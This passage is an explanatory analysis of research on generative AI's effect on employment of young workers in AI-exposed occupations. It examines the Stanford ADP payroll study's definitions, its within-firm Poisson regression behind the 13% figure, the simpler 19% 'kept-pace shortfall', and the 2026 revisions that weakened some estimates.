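If AI mainly affects beginners, both kinds of error should make the measured gap between young and older workers too small. But the errors are probably not spread evenly across occupations. Warehouses, kitchens and building sites often hire people straight from high school, so many of their 22-to-25-year-olds already know the job, whereas most accountants and software developers of that age are in their first or second year. Comparing exposed with less exposed young workers therefore partly means comparing new workers with fairly experienced ones, and a general reluctance to hire beginners could widen the gap between these groups even if AI had no effect.

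The similar gap at ages 18 to 21 partly addresses this, because many people in less exposed occupations start at that age. However, few people that age have finished a degree, so the exposed workers among them are more likely to be receptionists or bank tellers than accountants, and the check provides little evidence about graduate jobs.

The main sample excludes part-time workers. If an employer cuts a young clerk's hours and reclassifies her as part-time, she drops out of the sample as though she had left her job. Such moves are unlikely to explain the decline, because the results are similar when the researchers include part-time and temporary workers. But the researchers do not show these workers separately, so a different trend among part-timers could go unnoticed.

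Other researchers classify the job instead of the person. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, use LinkedIn résumés covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. Revelio Labs, which supplies the data, uses an algorithm to assign each position a seniority level. By this method, the teacher turned programmer would probably count as junior, and a 25-year-old team leader would not.

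Seniority is closer than age to what people usually mean by entry-level, but it is harder to measure consistently. People write their own profiles, and although employers can't redefine age, they can change what they call a job without changing the work. Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for such drift in the wording of job titles and in workers' experience, and found none that mattered.

Whether a study defines entry-level by age or seniority may affect its results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis of remote work and reached a different conclusion. One possible reason they listed was that they used age, while the original analysis used Revelio's seniority codes. Studies that use age also differ on the range. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, defines early-career workers as those aged 22 to 24.

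### Counting jobs

The outcome in the employment results is headcount, the number of matches between a worker and a firm. Someone with full-time jobs at two firms in the sample counts twice, but this applies to fewer than 0.1% of workers in any month. Everyone else counts once, regardless of pay or overtime.

Headcount can fall without a rise in unemployment. A young developer who disappears from the sample may be out of work, but she may also have gone to graduate school or joined a firm the sample doesn't cover. Headcount also isn't adjusted for the number of young people in the country. If there were 3% fewer 22-to-25-year-olds, employment could fall by 3% without anyone's chances of having a job getting worse. This is one reason to look at the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations, which a smaller generation should not affect much.

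### Fewer hires or more exits

Employment in an occupation can shrink because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave. Young workers already in exposed jobs mostly keep their jobs in the first case but lose them in the second.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears on a firm's payroll but was not there the month before, and a separation when a worker on the payroll one month is gone the next. They add up each over twelve months and divide by the group's headcount at the start. If a group has 1,000 workers in January and firms hire 300 and lose 280 over the next year, the hiring rate is 30% and the separation rate is 28%.

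These rates are not comparable with the official monthly ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides one month's hires by the number of employees paid in that month, which gives much lower figures (St. Louis Fed, *The Effects of a “Low-Fire, Low-Hire” Economy on Workers*, 2026).

Hires and separations do not account for every change in a group's size. People also have birthdays and change occupations, so for each age and exposure group:

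change in headcount = hires − separations + net arrivals through ageing + net arrivals from other exposure groups

The researchers compared the most and least exposed quintiles using the panel of firms present since 2018. Hiring and separation rates had largely returned to their pre-pandemic levels by 2022. Both have since fallen at all ages and in both quintiles. Among young workers, separation rates fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, but hiring rates diverged after 2022. The researchers found no meaningful change in the rates at which people aged out of a group or switched between quintiles.

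The Stanford researchers conclude that the employment gap comes from reduced hiring. The arithmetic supports this conclusion, because a group that fewer people are leaving can shrink only if the number joining falls by more. Hosseini and Lichtinger define entry-level differently but reach the same conclusion about junior jobs at firms that adopted generative AI.

The evidence is weaker on whether young workers are losing jobs to AI. The payroll data count a separation whenever a worker is no longer on the payroll, so resignations and dismissals look identical. When jobs are hard to find, fewer people resign, so total separations can fall even while layoffs rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe falling separations as the opposite of what displacement would imply, which is true of the total but not necessarily of layoffs. They also cite suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among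 college-educated workers in AI-exposed jobs in California.

Exits and hires also affect each other, as the researchers acknowledge. If fewer clerks resign, an employer has fewer vacancies to fill and will hire less, even if it wants the same number of clerks. That could explain part of the fall in hiring, but not the fall in headcount.

A hiring rate can also recover without the lost openings coming back, because it divides hires by the number of people employed. If a group shrinks from 1,000 workers to 800 and annual hires drop from 300 to 240, the hiring rate is 30% in both years, although 60 fewer people found a job. Tucker found something like this in government data, where the rate of early-career hiring in the most exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025 because the number of people employed there had fallen.

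### The "low-hire, low-fire" objection

Hiring has also slowed outside exposed occupations. In September 2025 Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, described the whole American economy as a "low-firing, low-hiring environment". In the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), William Rodgers and Alice Kassens argue that such an economy is particularly hard on the young, because firms keep their existing staff while newcomers depend on vacancies. Between April 2023 and the time of their post, the share of recent graduates with a job fell by 3.2 percentage points nationally, while the share of 25-to-64-year-olds with a job barely changed. Rodgers and Kassens regard the business cycle as the main cause.

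In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that studies work and wages, likewise presents the low hiring rate as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties.

This explains why young workers do worse than older ones. Because workers age into and out of the group, it can also explain the other part of the Stanford result, the difference between exposed and less exposed young workers. For example, if an office and a warehouse each employ 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25, spread evenly across the four years, about 250 in each group turn 26 within a year. The warehouse employs many people from the age of 18, so 200 of its 21-year-olds turn 22 and replace most of those who leave the group. The office recruits graduates and has only 50 workers aged 21. If both employers stop hiring and nobody quits, a year later there are 950 young warehouse workers and 800 young office workers.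 The office group is then 16% smaller than if it had kept pace with the warehouse group, even though AI played no part. Among workers in their forties, the same freeze would leave no such gap, since about as many people enter the age group as leave it.

The numbers in this example are invented, and real hiring freezes are never this complete. But the example reproduces the study's main findings: employment fell among young workers, with the decline concentrated in exposed occupations, and changed little among older workers.

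Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer several replies. One is that the rate at which workers age out of the group has not changed. This rules out a sudden rise in the number turning 26, but the objection requires only a steady loss of workers whom firms no longer replace. Another is that firms have cut hiring of exposed young workers, but not of other workers, below the level needed to replace those who leave. This does little more than restate the decline, because a general hiring freeze would have the same result in whichever group depended most on new recruits.

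Their better reply is that they see the gap at ages 18 to 21 and in occupations that do not require a degree. In the example, this is like comparing the warehouse with an office that also recruits at 18. A gap that persists in that comparison is hard to attribute to ageing.

The pandemic is further evidence against the objection, although the researchers mention it mainly as a reason for caution about earlier trends. Hiring rates fell sharply in 2020, but less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. So a general slump in hiring does not always hit exposed workers hardest. The pandemic slump was unusual, though, because restaurants and shops closed while office staff worked from home.

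A more direct test would check whether hiring of exposed young workers has fallen by a larger proportion than other hiring. The researchers' chart doesn't show this because it gives changes since 2019 in percentage points, without the starting rates. A five-point drop would cut a 20% hiring rate by a quarter but a 40% rate by an eighth.

The general slowdown and AI may both be hurting young workers' job prospects. A second post, the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, again finds that the business cycle is the main factor, but that growing demand for AI skills separately explains a meaningful share of the decline. It suggests that employers now expect more of beginners. This is different from AI doing beginners' work, though either would reduce entry-level hiring.

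### Pay

If employers want fewer young workers in exposed occupations, pay might fall as well as employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with inflation-adjusted annual base pay. Across all workers, they found little difference in pay trends by age or exposure.

Averages can mislead when hiring slows. Beginners usually earn the least, so a firm that stops recruiting them will see its average pay rise even if nobody gets a raise. In the 2026 revision the researchers therefore added separate results for workers who stayed at the same firm and for new hires:

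| Group | Base pay since November 2022, after inflation |
|---|---|
| All workers | Little difference by age or exposure |
| Workers who stayed at their firm | Slower growth in more exposed jobs, but not only among the young |
| New hires aged 22 to 25 | No obvious relationship with exposure |
| Older new hires | Modestly faster growth in more exposed jobs |

All these differences are small compared with the employment gap of roughly 20 percentage points. The steady starting pay of young hires also counts against the alternative explanation that graduates have lost interest in exposed occupations, because firms short of applicants would normally have to offer more. Young software developers are a partial exception, since their pay grew faster than older developers' pay for a time. The researchers suggest that firms may have cut hiring mainly among lower-paid engineers, which would raise average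 pay, or that fewer young developers were looking for work.

Demand for young workers can fall while their pay stays stable. Employers rarely cut base salaries and often prefer to leave posts unfilled, so a fall in demand may reduce hiring long before it reduces wages. Firms may also now offer the old starting salary only to stronger candidates. In that case, pay for a given level of ability has fallen, but average pay for new hires looks unchanged.

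AI could also raise wages in some occupations and lower them in others, so the effects could cancel out overall. The researchers cite David Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that the effect on wages depends on which tasks a technology takes over. Automating the simple parts of a job leaves work that requires more expertise and may pay better, though fewer people do it, while automating the expert parts may lower wages.

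The largest gap in the pay data is that the study counts only base salary, leaving out bonuses, commissions, overtime, tips and equity, or company shares. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that these extras are largest in the highly paid, highly exposed occupations where a change would matter most. Suppose a software company used to offer new developers a salary of $120,000 and $40,000 a year in shares, and now offers the same salary with $10,000 a year in shares. New developers' total pay has fallen by almost a fifth, but the study would record no change.

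## The regression that produced the 13% figure

The 13% figure comes from comparing young workers in exposed and less exposed occupations within the same firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this because the two groups tend to have different employers, so trouble in one industry could look like an effect of AI. Software companies, for example, hire many young developers and few young cleaners, and hotel chains do the opposite. If software companies had gone through three bad years for reasons unrelated to AI, employment would have fallen among exposed young workers and held up among the rest.

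### The equation

The researchers ran the regression separately for each age group. For every firm, they counted the full-time workers of that age in each exposure quintile and each month. The data for the August 2025 version cover 55 months, so each firm supplies up to 275 counts. The regression accounts for the counts with three terms:

log E[y(f, q, t)] = γ(q, t) + α(f, q) + β(f, t)

On the left, y(f, q, t) is the number of workers at firm f in quintile q in month t, E means the expected value, and log is the natural logarithm. Logarithms put percentage changes on a common scale. A 20% fall always subtracts 0.22, whether the firm started with 10 workers or 1,000. The terms on the right are:

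- α(f, q), the firm-by-quintile effect. It has one value for each quintile at each firm and accounts for lasting differences in size. A software company always has more developers than cleaners, for example.
- β(f, t), the firm-by-month effect. It has a new value for each firm every month, shared by all five quintiles. It accounts for anything that changes the firm's employment of that age group by the same percentage in every quintile. (It has nothing to do with the exposure score, which is also called beta.)
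- γ(q, t), the coefficient the researchers want to know. It measures how far employment in quintile q has moved away from employment in quintile 1 since the starting month, on average across firms.

Economists call α and β fixed effects because each removes everything that a group of observations has in common. The published equation writes γ(q, t) as a double sum of terms that switch on and off, but the meaning is the same.

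The researchers set γ to zero for quintile 1 in every month, and for every quintile in October 2022. All the other coefficients are therefore relative to the least exposed occupations and to the month before ChatGPT's release. With one firm and two quintiles, the coefficient reduces to a subtraction:

γ = change in log employment in quintile 5 − change in log employment in quintile 1

This regression is an event study, which estimates the gap between groups in each month before and after a chosen date. It produces 216 coefficients for each age group (four quintiles times 54 months). The 13% figure comes from just one of these, the coefficient for workers aged 22 to 25 in quintile 5 at the end of the data.

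### Why the researchers used a Poisson regression

An ordinary regression on the logarithm of each count can't include zeros, because zero has no logarithm. A firm with a dozen young employees will often have none in one of the quintiles, and dropping those zeros would hide some of the changes the study is meant to measure. If an insurance office had two young claims clerks and replaced neither when they left, it would disappear from the quintile 5 data just as its employment there reached zero.

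Many researchers add one to every count before taking logarithms. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, showed that the result then depends on the unit of measurement. If a firm goes from no young clerks to one, the logarithm rises by 0.69 when employment is measured in workers, but by 3.71 when it is measured in weekly hours, at 40 per worker. If a firm goes from 100 clerks to 110, the rise is nearly the same in both units, about 0.09 in workers and 0.10 in hours. The choice of unit therefore changes how much a change from zero counts compared with an ordinary change.

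The problem is common. Chen and Roth reran analyses from *American Economic Review* papers that used a closely related transformation. In half of the papers, multiplying the outcome by 100, as when converting dollars to cents, changed the estimated effect by more than 100%.

A Poisson regression models the logarithm of the expected count, not the expected logarithm of the count, so it can include individual counts of zero. For example, 0 has no logarithm, but the average of 0, 1 and 2 is 1, which does. Chen and Roth list Poisson regression among the sound alternatives because it expresses an effect as a percentage of the baseline average, whatever the unit. The Stanford economists cite Chen and Roth's paper as their reason for using the method.

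This choice also gives large employers more weight, which is more useful for a study of workers' prospects. If one firm cuts its young staff in exposed jobs from 100 to 90 and another doubles its own from 2 to 4, the average percentage change is a 45% rise. But total employment has fallen from 102 to 94, or by 8%, and a simple Poisson regression on these counts gives that 8% fall.

Poisson regression still cannot handle a group in which every count is zero. If a firm never had a young worker in quintile 1, no finite value of α fits the data best. *ppmlhdfe* (2019) describes a program that finds and drops the observations causing this problem. In its six-observation example, a standard command returned unreliable estimates for all three coefficients, and dropping one observation fixed the problem. The Stanford regression therefore needs each firm to have at least one young worker in every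 month, and at least one in each quintile at some point.

### What the firm-by-month term removes

In a simplified example, a software company and a distributor each have 1,000 young workers in October 2022, all in either the most exposed or the least exposed quintile.

| | Most exposed, October 2022 | Most exposed, July 2025 | Least exposed, October 2022 | Least exposed, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
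| Software company | 900 | 720 | 100 | 80 |
| Distributor | 100 | 110 | 900 | 990 |
| Both firms | 1,000 | 830 | 1,000 | 1,070 |

Across both firms, exposed employment fell 17% and less exposed employment grew 7%, which is a relative decline of 22%. But both groups shrank by a fifth at the software company and grew by a tenth at the distributor. The regression assigns these changes to β, which is −0.22 for the software company and +0.10 for the distributor in July 2025. The coefficient γ is therefore zero, and the regression shows no relative decline.

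Now suppose the software company ended with 648 exposed workers instead of 720, and the distributor with 99 instead of 110. Exposed employment at each firm would then be 10% lower than if it had changed at the same rate as less exposed employment. The relative decline in the combined figures is 30%, but γ is −0.105, the logarithm of 0.9, because the regression measures only the part of the gap that arose inside the firms.

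The regression cannot determine why that part arose. Both firms may have given AI work that young developers and accountants used to do, or both may have hired too many office workers in 2021 and then let their numbers fall. Any shock that hits particular occupations in every firm remains in γ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the firm-by-month term would not rule out excessive hiring of exposed workers after the pandemic as an explanation. They also consider whether higher interest rates hit exposed occupations harder within firms.

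A general hiring freeze can also leave a gap. Because the researchers run the regression separately by age, β removes the effect of a firm employing, say, 10% fewer young people in every quintile. But exposed jobs lose young workers faster in a freeze, as in the example of the office and the warehouse, and γ includes that difference.

The term can also remove real effects of AI. If a translation agency loses customers to chatbots and shrinks by a fifth in every quintile, the regression counts the decline as a bad period for the firm. The within-firm estimate then understates AI's effect on young workers.

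Shifts of work inside a firm have the opposite effect. Suppose a firm has 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in less exposed ones, and moves six jobs from the first group to the second. The groups now have 94 and 106 workers, and the difference between the logarithms of those numbers is 0.12, the size of the estimate behind the 13% figure. But the firm employs as many young people as before, and the number in exposed jobs has fallen by only 6%.

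### Which firms the estimate covers

For the 2025 versions, the researchers did not use every firm in the ADP sample. A firm had to meet two conditions:

- It employed at least 10 workers of the age group in every month.
- It had at least 100 worker-months in each of the five quintiles. A worker-month is one worker employed for one month, so over 55 months this means an average of about two workers per quintile.

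The 10-worker minimum favors large firms. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a firm with a typical age mix needs more than 100 full-time employees to have 10 of them.

The other condition is that a firm must employ young workers at every level of exposure, from cleaners or forklift operators to accountants or customer service agents. Manufacturers, hospital groups and hotel chains often have such a mix. A software start-up or an accounting practice with no young manual workers does not qualify. Some restriction is unavoidable, because a firm without workers in quintile 1 has no one to compare its exposed workers with. But this restriction means the 13% figure leaves out many of the specialized firms where developers and accountants begin their careers.

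The rule of 10 workers also depends on the outcome that the study measures. A firm that had 14 young employees in October 2022 and 9 in early 2025 drops out of the regression, along with its records from before the cut. Firms that reduced their young staff sharply are therefore more likely to be missing. If most of those cuts were in exposed jobs, the rule makes the estimated decline too small.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote in a footnote to both 2025 versions that the results were not sensitive to these restrictions. They later published estimates under several sets of filters, so readers can check this for the newer data.

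### The August 2025 result

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a relative decline in employment of 12 log points for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile. A log point is a change of 0.01 in a quantity's natural logarithm, or about one percent when changes are small. Estimates for older age groups were generally much smaller, and none was statistically significant.

The researchers described the 12 log points as comparable to the gap in the raw data. They concluded that shocks at firms that happened to employ many exposed young workers did not cause the decline. This was a strong point in the original paper, because if bad years at particular firms had created the gap, it should have shrunk once the comparison was within firms.

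The estimate was less precise than its prominence suggests. In the 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the original figure as 11.7 log points, with a p-value of 0.02. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero. This one implies a standard error of about 5 log points and a plausible range of roughly 2 to 22 log points. The researchers calculated the standard errors by treating each firm as one unit ("clustering" by firm). This is sensible because a firm's staff changes little from month to month, so 55 months of data from one firm contain much less information than data from 55 separate firms.

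The decline with firm-by-month effects also began later than the raw gap, in 2024 instead of late 2022 or 2023. The later start fits the AI explanation somewhat better, but it also means the regression shows a shorter period of decline than the raw charts do.

### From log points to 13%

A coefficient of −0.12 corresponds to a relative fall of 11.3%, because exp(−0.12) is 0.887. If employment of a firm's least exposed young workers grew by 10%, employment of its most exposed young workers would be 1.10 × 0.887 = 0.976 of its starting level, a drop of about 2.4%.

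The published figure of 13% does not match this conversion. It does match exp(0.12) − 1, which is 12.7%. The same is true of the November 2025 version, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues report 15 log points in the text and 16% in the abstract:

| Version | Log points | Fall of the exposed group relative to the less exposed: 1 − exp(−x) | Lead of the less exposed group over the exposed: exp(x) − 1 | Published |
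|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 12 | 11.3% | 12.7% | 13% |
| November 2025 | 15 | 13.9% | 16.2% | 16% |

Both conversions describe the same gap but use different baselines. If employment is 100 in the less exposed group and 88.7 in the exposed group, the gap is 11.3% of the less exposed group's employment and 12.7% of the exposed group's. A "relative decline" of the exposed group would normally mean 11.3%.

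None of the three versions explains how the researchers converted log points into percentages. They probably used exp(x) − 1, since it matches in both cases, but the match does not prove it. The 13% figure also requires rounding the more exact coefficient of 11.7 log points to 12 before converting it. With 11.7, exp(x) − 1 gives 12.4%, while 1 − exp(−x) gives a fall of 11.0%.

The difference of about two percentage points is small compared with the uncertainty of the estimate and does not change the direction or significance of the result. But it matters when people compare the 13% with figures from studies that use the usual conversion.

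### The estimate in the 2026 data

For the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the regression again with data through June 2026 and November 2022 as the starting month. They made minimal filters their first choice, requiring only what the Poisson method needs, and also repeated the analysis with the original ones. These are the estimates for workers aged 22 to 25, in log points relative to quintile 1:

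| | August 2025 version, original filters | June 2026 data, original filters | June 2026 data, minimal filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quintile 5 (most exposed) | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −6.8 (p = 0.03) |
| Quintile 4 | −10.5 (p = 0.02) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

Under the original filters, the estimate behind the headline figure fell by more than half and is no longer statistically significant. Its plausible range now runs from a fall of about 15 log points to a rise of about 4. That range includes no decline, but it also includes the original estimate of a fall of 11.7 log points, so the new result does not show that the original was wrong. The estimate for quintile 4 changed little and remains significant.

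With minimal filters, the decline in quintile 5 is 6.8 log points, or 6.6%, and it is significant. As the filters tighten through intermediate levels, the decline goes from about 7 log points to 6 and then 5 in quintile 5, and from 11 to 12 and then 13 in quintile 4. The size of the estimates therefore depends little on the filters, as the 2025 footnote stated, but the estimates become less precise because stricter filters leave fewer firms. The choice of filter now determines whether the decline in the most exposed quintile is significant.

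The revision describes the estimates for older workers in two slightly different ways. In the main text, the researchers call them small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the appendix, they report that some are significant under minimal filters, but much smaller than those for young workers or in the opposite direction. By either description, older workers had no decline comparable to that of young workers in quintile 4.

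#### Why it moved

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the change to their data processing. They improved the crosswalk that links ADP's occupation codes to the exposure scores and filled in missing occupation codes. They found that the within-firm estimates were more sensitive to these revisions than the raw comparisons were, but they do not report why, or how much each revision contributed.

The new data also include 11 more months, and the sample contains only firms with records in all of them. In their account of the revision, the researchers give new estimates only for June 2026. An estimate for July 2025 from the revised data would show how much of the difference comes from the processing and how much from later events. The extra months alone are unlikely to explain the difference, since the raw gap widened over that period.

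The 10-worker rule is not a convincing explanation either. It drops more firms over a longer period, because more will have fallen below 10 young workers at some point. But with the minimal filters, which let most of those firms back in, the estimate for quintile 5 is still only 6.8 log points.

The estimated decline became smaller in quintile 5 but slightly larger in quintile 4. Both estimates use quintile 1 as their baseline, so a change in the measured growth of quintile 1 should have moved them in the same direction. The cause therefore probably lies in quintile 5 itself or in the boundary between quintiles 4 and 5. For example, the pattern would appear if the improved crosswalk moved some shrinking occupations from quintile 5 to quintile 4. The researchers could test this by running the regression with the two quintiles combined, which would make the boundary irrelevant.

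#### What remains of the original claim

Under the original filters, the latest data no longer support the August 2025 claim of a decline within firms for the most exposed fifth of occupations. They better support a weaker claim that, within the same firms, employment of young workers in fairly exposed occupations has fallen relative to employment of those in the least exposed ones. The evidence is strongest in quintile 4, where the relative fall is hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.003).

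This pattern fits poorly with the AI explanation. If exposure to AI drives the decline, employment in the most exposed occupations should fall at least as much as in the next group. In the within-firm estimates, it now falls less. The difference between the two quintiles may not be statistically significant, and the exposure scores are too rough for anyone to expect a perfect order. Still, the case for an AI effect seemed clearest for customer service agents, developers and accountants, who are all in quintile 5.

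The new estimates also weaken the argument that the gap has little to do with which firms employ exposed young workers. In 2025, the within-firm estimate was about as large as the raw gap. In the 2026 data, the raw relative decline for quintile 5 is 19.3 percentage points in the panel of firms present since 2021, compared with 5 to 7 log points within firms. For quintile 4, the figures are 16.4 points and 11 to 13 log points. The comparison is rough, because the two methods weight workers differently and the within-firm regression leaves out specialized employers, but it suggests that much of the gap in the most exposed occupations now comes from differences between firms.

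In their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that the greater sensitivity of these estimates raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI has caused and how well it generalizes beyond the ADP sample. A gap between firms could come from interest rates, the end of a pandemic boom or any other trouble at employers of young office workers. It could also come from AI, if AI has hurt the business of firms like the translation agency or led firms that do mostly exposed work to hire fewer people of every kind. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know which firms adopted AI and when, which the anonymous payroll records cannot show.

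## The simpler comparison that gives 19%

The August 2026 headline figure needs only four headcounts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat exposure quintiles 4 and 5 as the exposed group and quintiles 1 to 3 as the comparison group. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the comparison group. If both groups start at 1, they end at 0.89 and 1.10:

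0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Exposed employment was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as employment in the comparison group, a gap called the kept-pace shortfall. The shortfall is smaller than the 21-percentage-point difference between the two changes because it is a share of 1.10, the level exposed employment would have reached, rather than of the starting level of 1.

### What the 19% means in jobs

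In November 2022, the exposed group accounted for about 57% of young workers' jobs in the ADP sample. For every 1,000 young workers at that date, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if the exposed group had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quintiles 4 and 5 | 570 | 507 | 627 |
| Quintiles 1 to 3 | 430 | 473 | 473 |
| All young workers | 1,000 | 980 | 1,100 |

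The shortfall is 120 jobs, or 19% of 627. Only 63 of those jobs existed in 2022 and were gone by 2026; the other 57 were never added. The comparison group gained 43 jobs, so total employment of young workers fell by only about 2% (1.9% in the researchers' figures).

The decline came mainly from reduced hiring, so many of the missing workers never had these jobs. The calculation also includes every cause of the gap, not just AI. It would therefore be wrong to say that young workers lost 19% of their jobs or that AI replaced 19% of young workers.

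The size of the shortfall depends on the assumption that exposed employment would otherwise have grown by 10%. If we assume instead that it would have grown by 6.3%, as total employment in the balanced panel did, the shortfall for exposed young workers is 16%. If we assume no growth, it is 11%.

The comparison group may also have grown because some young people who couldn't get exposed jobs took less exposed ones. Suppose that 20 of the 473 young people in less exposed jobs would have taken office jobs if firms had been hiring. Without that shift, the exposed group would have ended at 527 and the less exposed group at 453, and the shortfall would be 12% instead of 19%. Each person who shifts makes one group smaller and the other larger, so a shift of 2% of young workers would account for seven points of the gap. The researchers found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between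 quintiles, but this does not cover graduates who took a less exposed job from the start.

### Employment by age and exposure

Young workers in exposed occupations are the exception in the ADP sample:

| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ages 22 to 25, quintiles 4 and 5 | −11% |
| Ages 22 to 25, quintiles 1 to 3 | +10% |
| Ages 22 to 25, all occupations | −1.9% |
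| Ages 35 to 49, quintiles 4 and 5 | about +10% |
| Ages 35 to 40, all occupations | +11% |
| All ages, quintile 5 | about +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | about +6% |

In quintiles 1 to 3, employment grew by 5% to 16% in every age group, and growth did not clearly rise or fall with age. Young workers in less exposed jobs therefore did about as well as older workers, which would be surprising if employers had become less willing to employ young people in general.

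Total employment in the most exposed quintile, all ages combined, still grew because young workers are a small part of it. They held 7.4% of all jobs in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's version of the sample in November 2022, so a fall of more than a tenth in their employment lowers the total by only about 1%. The researchers can therefore report a large gap for young workers and no widespread job loss from the same data.

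### What the researchers gained and gave up

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now emphasize this comparison because it "requires no modeling choices". A reader can check it with a calculator. It also covers the specialized employers that the within-firm regression had to leave out, such as software start-ups without any young manual workers.

However, the calculation controls only for factors that affect young workers in both groups equally. If software companies had a bad year, the resulting job losses count toward the 19%. The earlier regression would have removed any of those losses that affected all of a company's young workers equally. The researchers also give no standard error for the 19%, so its margin of error is unknown.

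The comparison still depends on choices about the data, such as how to fill in missing job titles. For quintile 5 alone, employment among young workers falls 12% with the researchers' preferred rule and 7% or 8% with the alternatives. If switching rules changed the figure for the whole exposed group by a similar amount and left the comparison group's figure unchanged, the shortfall would be about 15% instead of 19%.

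The comparison also runs from a November to a June, and landscaping firms and hotels usually need more staff in summer. If the researchers did not adjust for this, some of the comparison group's growth could be seasonal.

### Why 13% did not rise to 19%

Some press reports presented the 19% as an increase from the earlier 13%, although the 19% comes from a simple comparison and the 13% from a within-firm regression. The two figures also seem to use different baselines, because the 13% matches a calculation that divides the gap by the exposed group's employment. Calculated that way, the June 2026 gap would be 24% (1.10 ÷ 0.89 = 1.24).

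Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the kept-pace shortfall at 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026, but their within-firm estimate for quintile 5 shrank between the two versions.

Even the rise from 15% to 19% may come partly from new data processing, not only from change over time. The researchers give the 15% for the July 2025 "data vintage", a term economists use for a dataset as it stood at a particular release. If they calculated it from the original 2025 data, it predates the improved occupation matching and the filling of missing job titles.

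Most of the widening was probably real. In the August 2025 version, young employment in the exposed group was down 6%. Combined with a 15% shortfall, that implies the comparison group grew by about 11%, close to the 10% in the latest data. The comparison group's growth therefore barely changed between versions, while the exposed group's decline grew from 6% to 11%.

### Monthly readings since the revision

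The lab and ADP Research publish monthly figures on their Canaries Dashboard. These show the change from the same month a year earlier, which avoids the seasonal problem but means they are not comparable with the 19%. Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard* (2026), gave the figures for June, and Richardson, in the next *Canaries Dashboard* post, gave those for July:

| | Year to June 2026 | Year to July 2026 |
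|---|---|---|
| Ages 22 to 25, high exposure | −4.3% | −3.0% |
| Ages 22 to 25, least exposed | flat | flat |
| Ages 26 to 30, high exposure | −2.6% | −2.1% |
| Ages 26 to 30, least exposed | +0.9% | +1.8% |
| All ages, high exposure | −0.2% | +0.1% |
| All ages, least exposed | +0.6% | +1.1% |

The dashboard's June reading supports the rise in the shortfall, which is how far exposed employment is below the level it would have reached if it had kept pace with the comparison group. If exposed employment starts 15% below that level and falls another 4.3% while the comparison group stays flat, it ends up 19% below (0.85 × 0.957 = 0.81). The match is only rough because the dashboard uses different firms and occupation groups.

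In July, employment of young workers in highly exposed jobs was lower than a year earlier for the 34th month in a row, though it did not necessarily fall from each month to the next. The smaller yearly decline in July is weak evidence of a recovery, because a yearly decline can shrink when the same month of the previous year was unusually poor.

In its October 2026 update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says the declines among exposed young workers are deepening. The update also reports rates for men and women separately, and those for young women show how a relative measure can mislead. Since November 2022, employment of young women has fallen by 4.5% a year in the most exposed quintile and grown by 1.3% a year in the least exposed. In the latest year, it fell by 5.4% in the most exposed quintile and 3.6% in the least exposed. The gap between the two groups grew more slowly that year,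 even though young women were doing worse in both.

### The gap measured occupation by occupation

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also estimate the gap with a long-difference regression. It is "long" because it uses the total change between two distant dates and ignores the months between them. For each age group, the researchers calculate the percentage change in employment in every occupation from November 2022 to June 2026 and fit this equation:

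g(o) = a + b₂Q₂(o) + b₃Q₃(o) + b₄Q₄(o) + b₅Q₅(o) + e(o)

Here g(o) is the change in occupation o. Each Q equals 1 if the occupation belongs to that quintile and 0 otherwise, and e(o) is the part of the change that the quintiles do not explain. The constant a is the average change in quintile 1, and b₅ is the average change in quintile 5 minus the average change in quintile 1.

The averages give more weight to occupations with more workers. If one occupation has 900 young workers and shrinks by 10%, while another has 100 and grows by 30%, the simple average is a 10% rise. The weighted average is a 6% fall, which matches the change in the total from 1,000 to 940.

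Without further controls, the regression is another way of comparing average growth. It also provides a standard error, which reflects how much occupations in the same quintile differ from one another, and researchers can add other characteristics of occupations as controls.

The baseline estimates for quintile 5 relative to quintile 1 are below, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

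| Age | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| 26 to 30 | −4.8 (3.3) | −7.4 (2.8) |
| 31 to 34 | −1.4 (3.0) | −3.0 (2.8) |
| 35 to 40 | +0.1 (3.1) | −3.2 (2.6) |
| 41 to 49 | +3.1 (3.2) | +1.7 (2.4) |
| 50 and over | −0.9 (2.9) | −1.7 (2.3) |

The gap among the youngest workers is very unlikely to be due to chance, since it is about five times its standard error in the 2018 panel and nearly six times in the 2021 panel. None of the estimates for workers over 35 is statistically distinguishable from zero.

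Employment of young workers rose in about 60% of the occupations in quintile 1 but in only about 30% of those in quintile 5, so a few large occupations do not account for the whole pattern.

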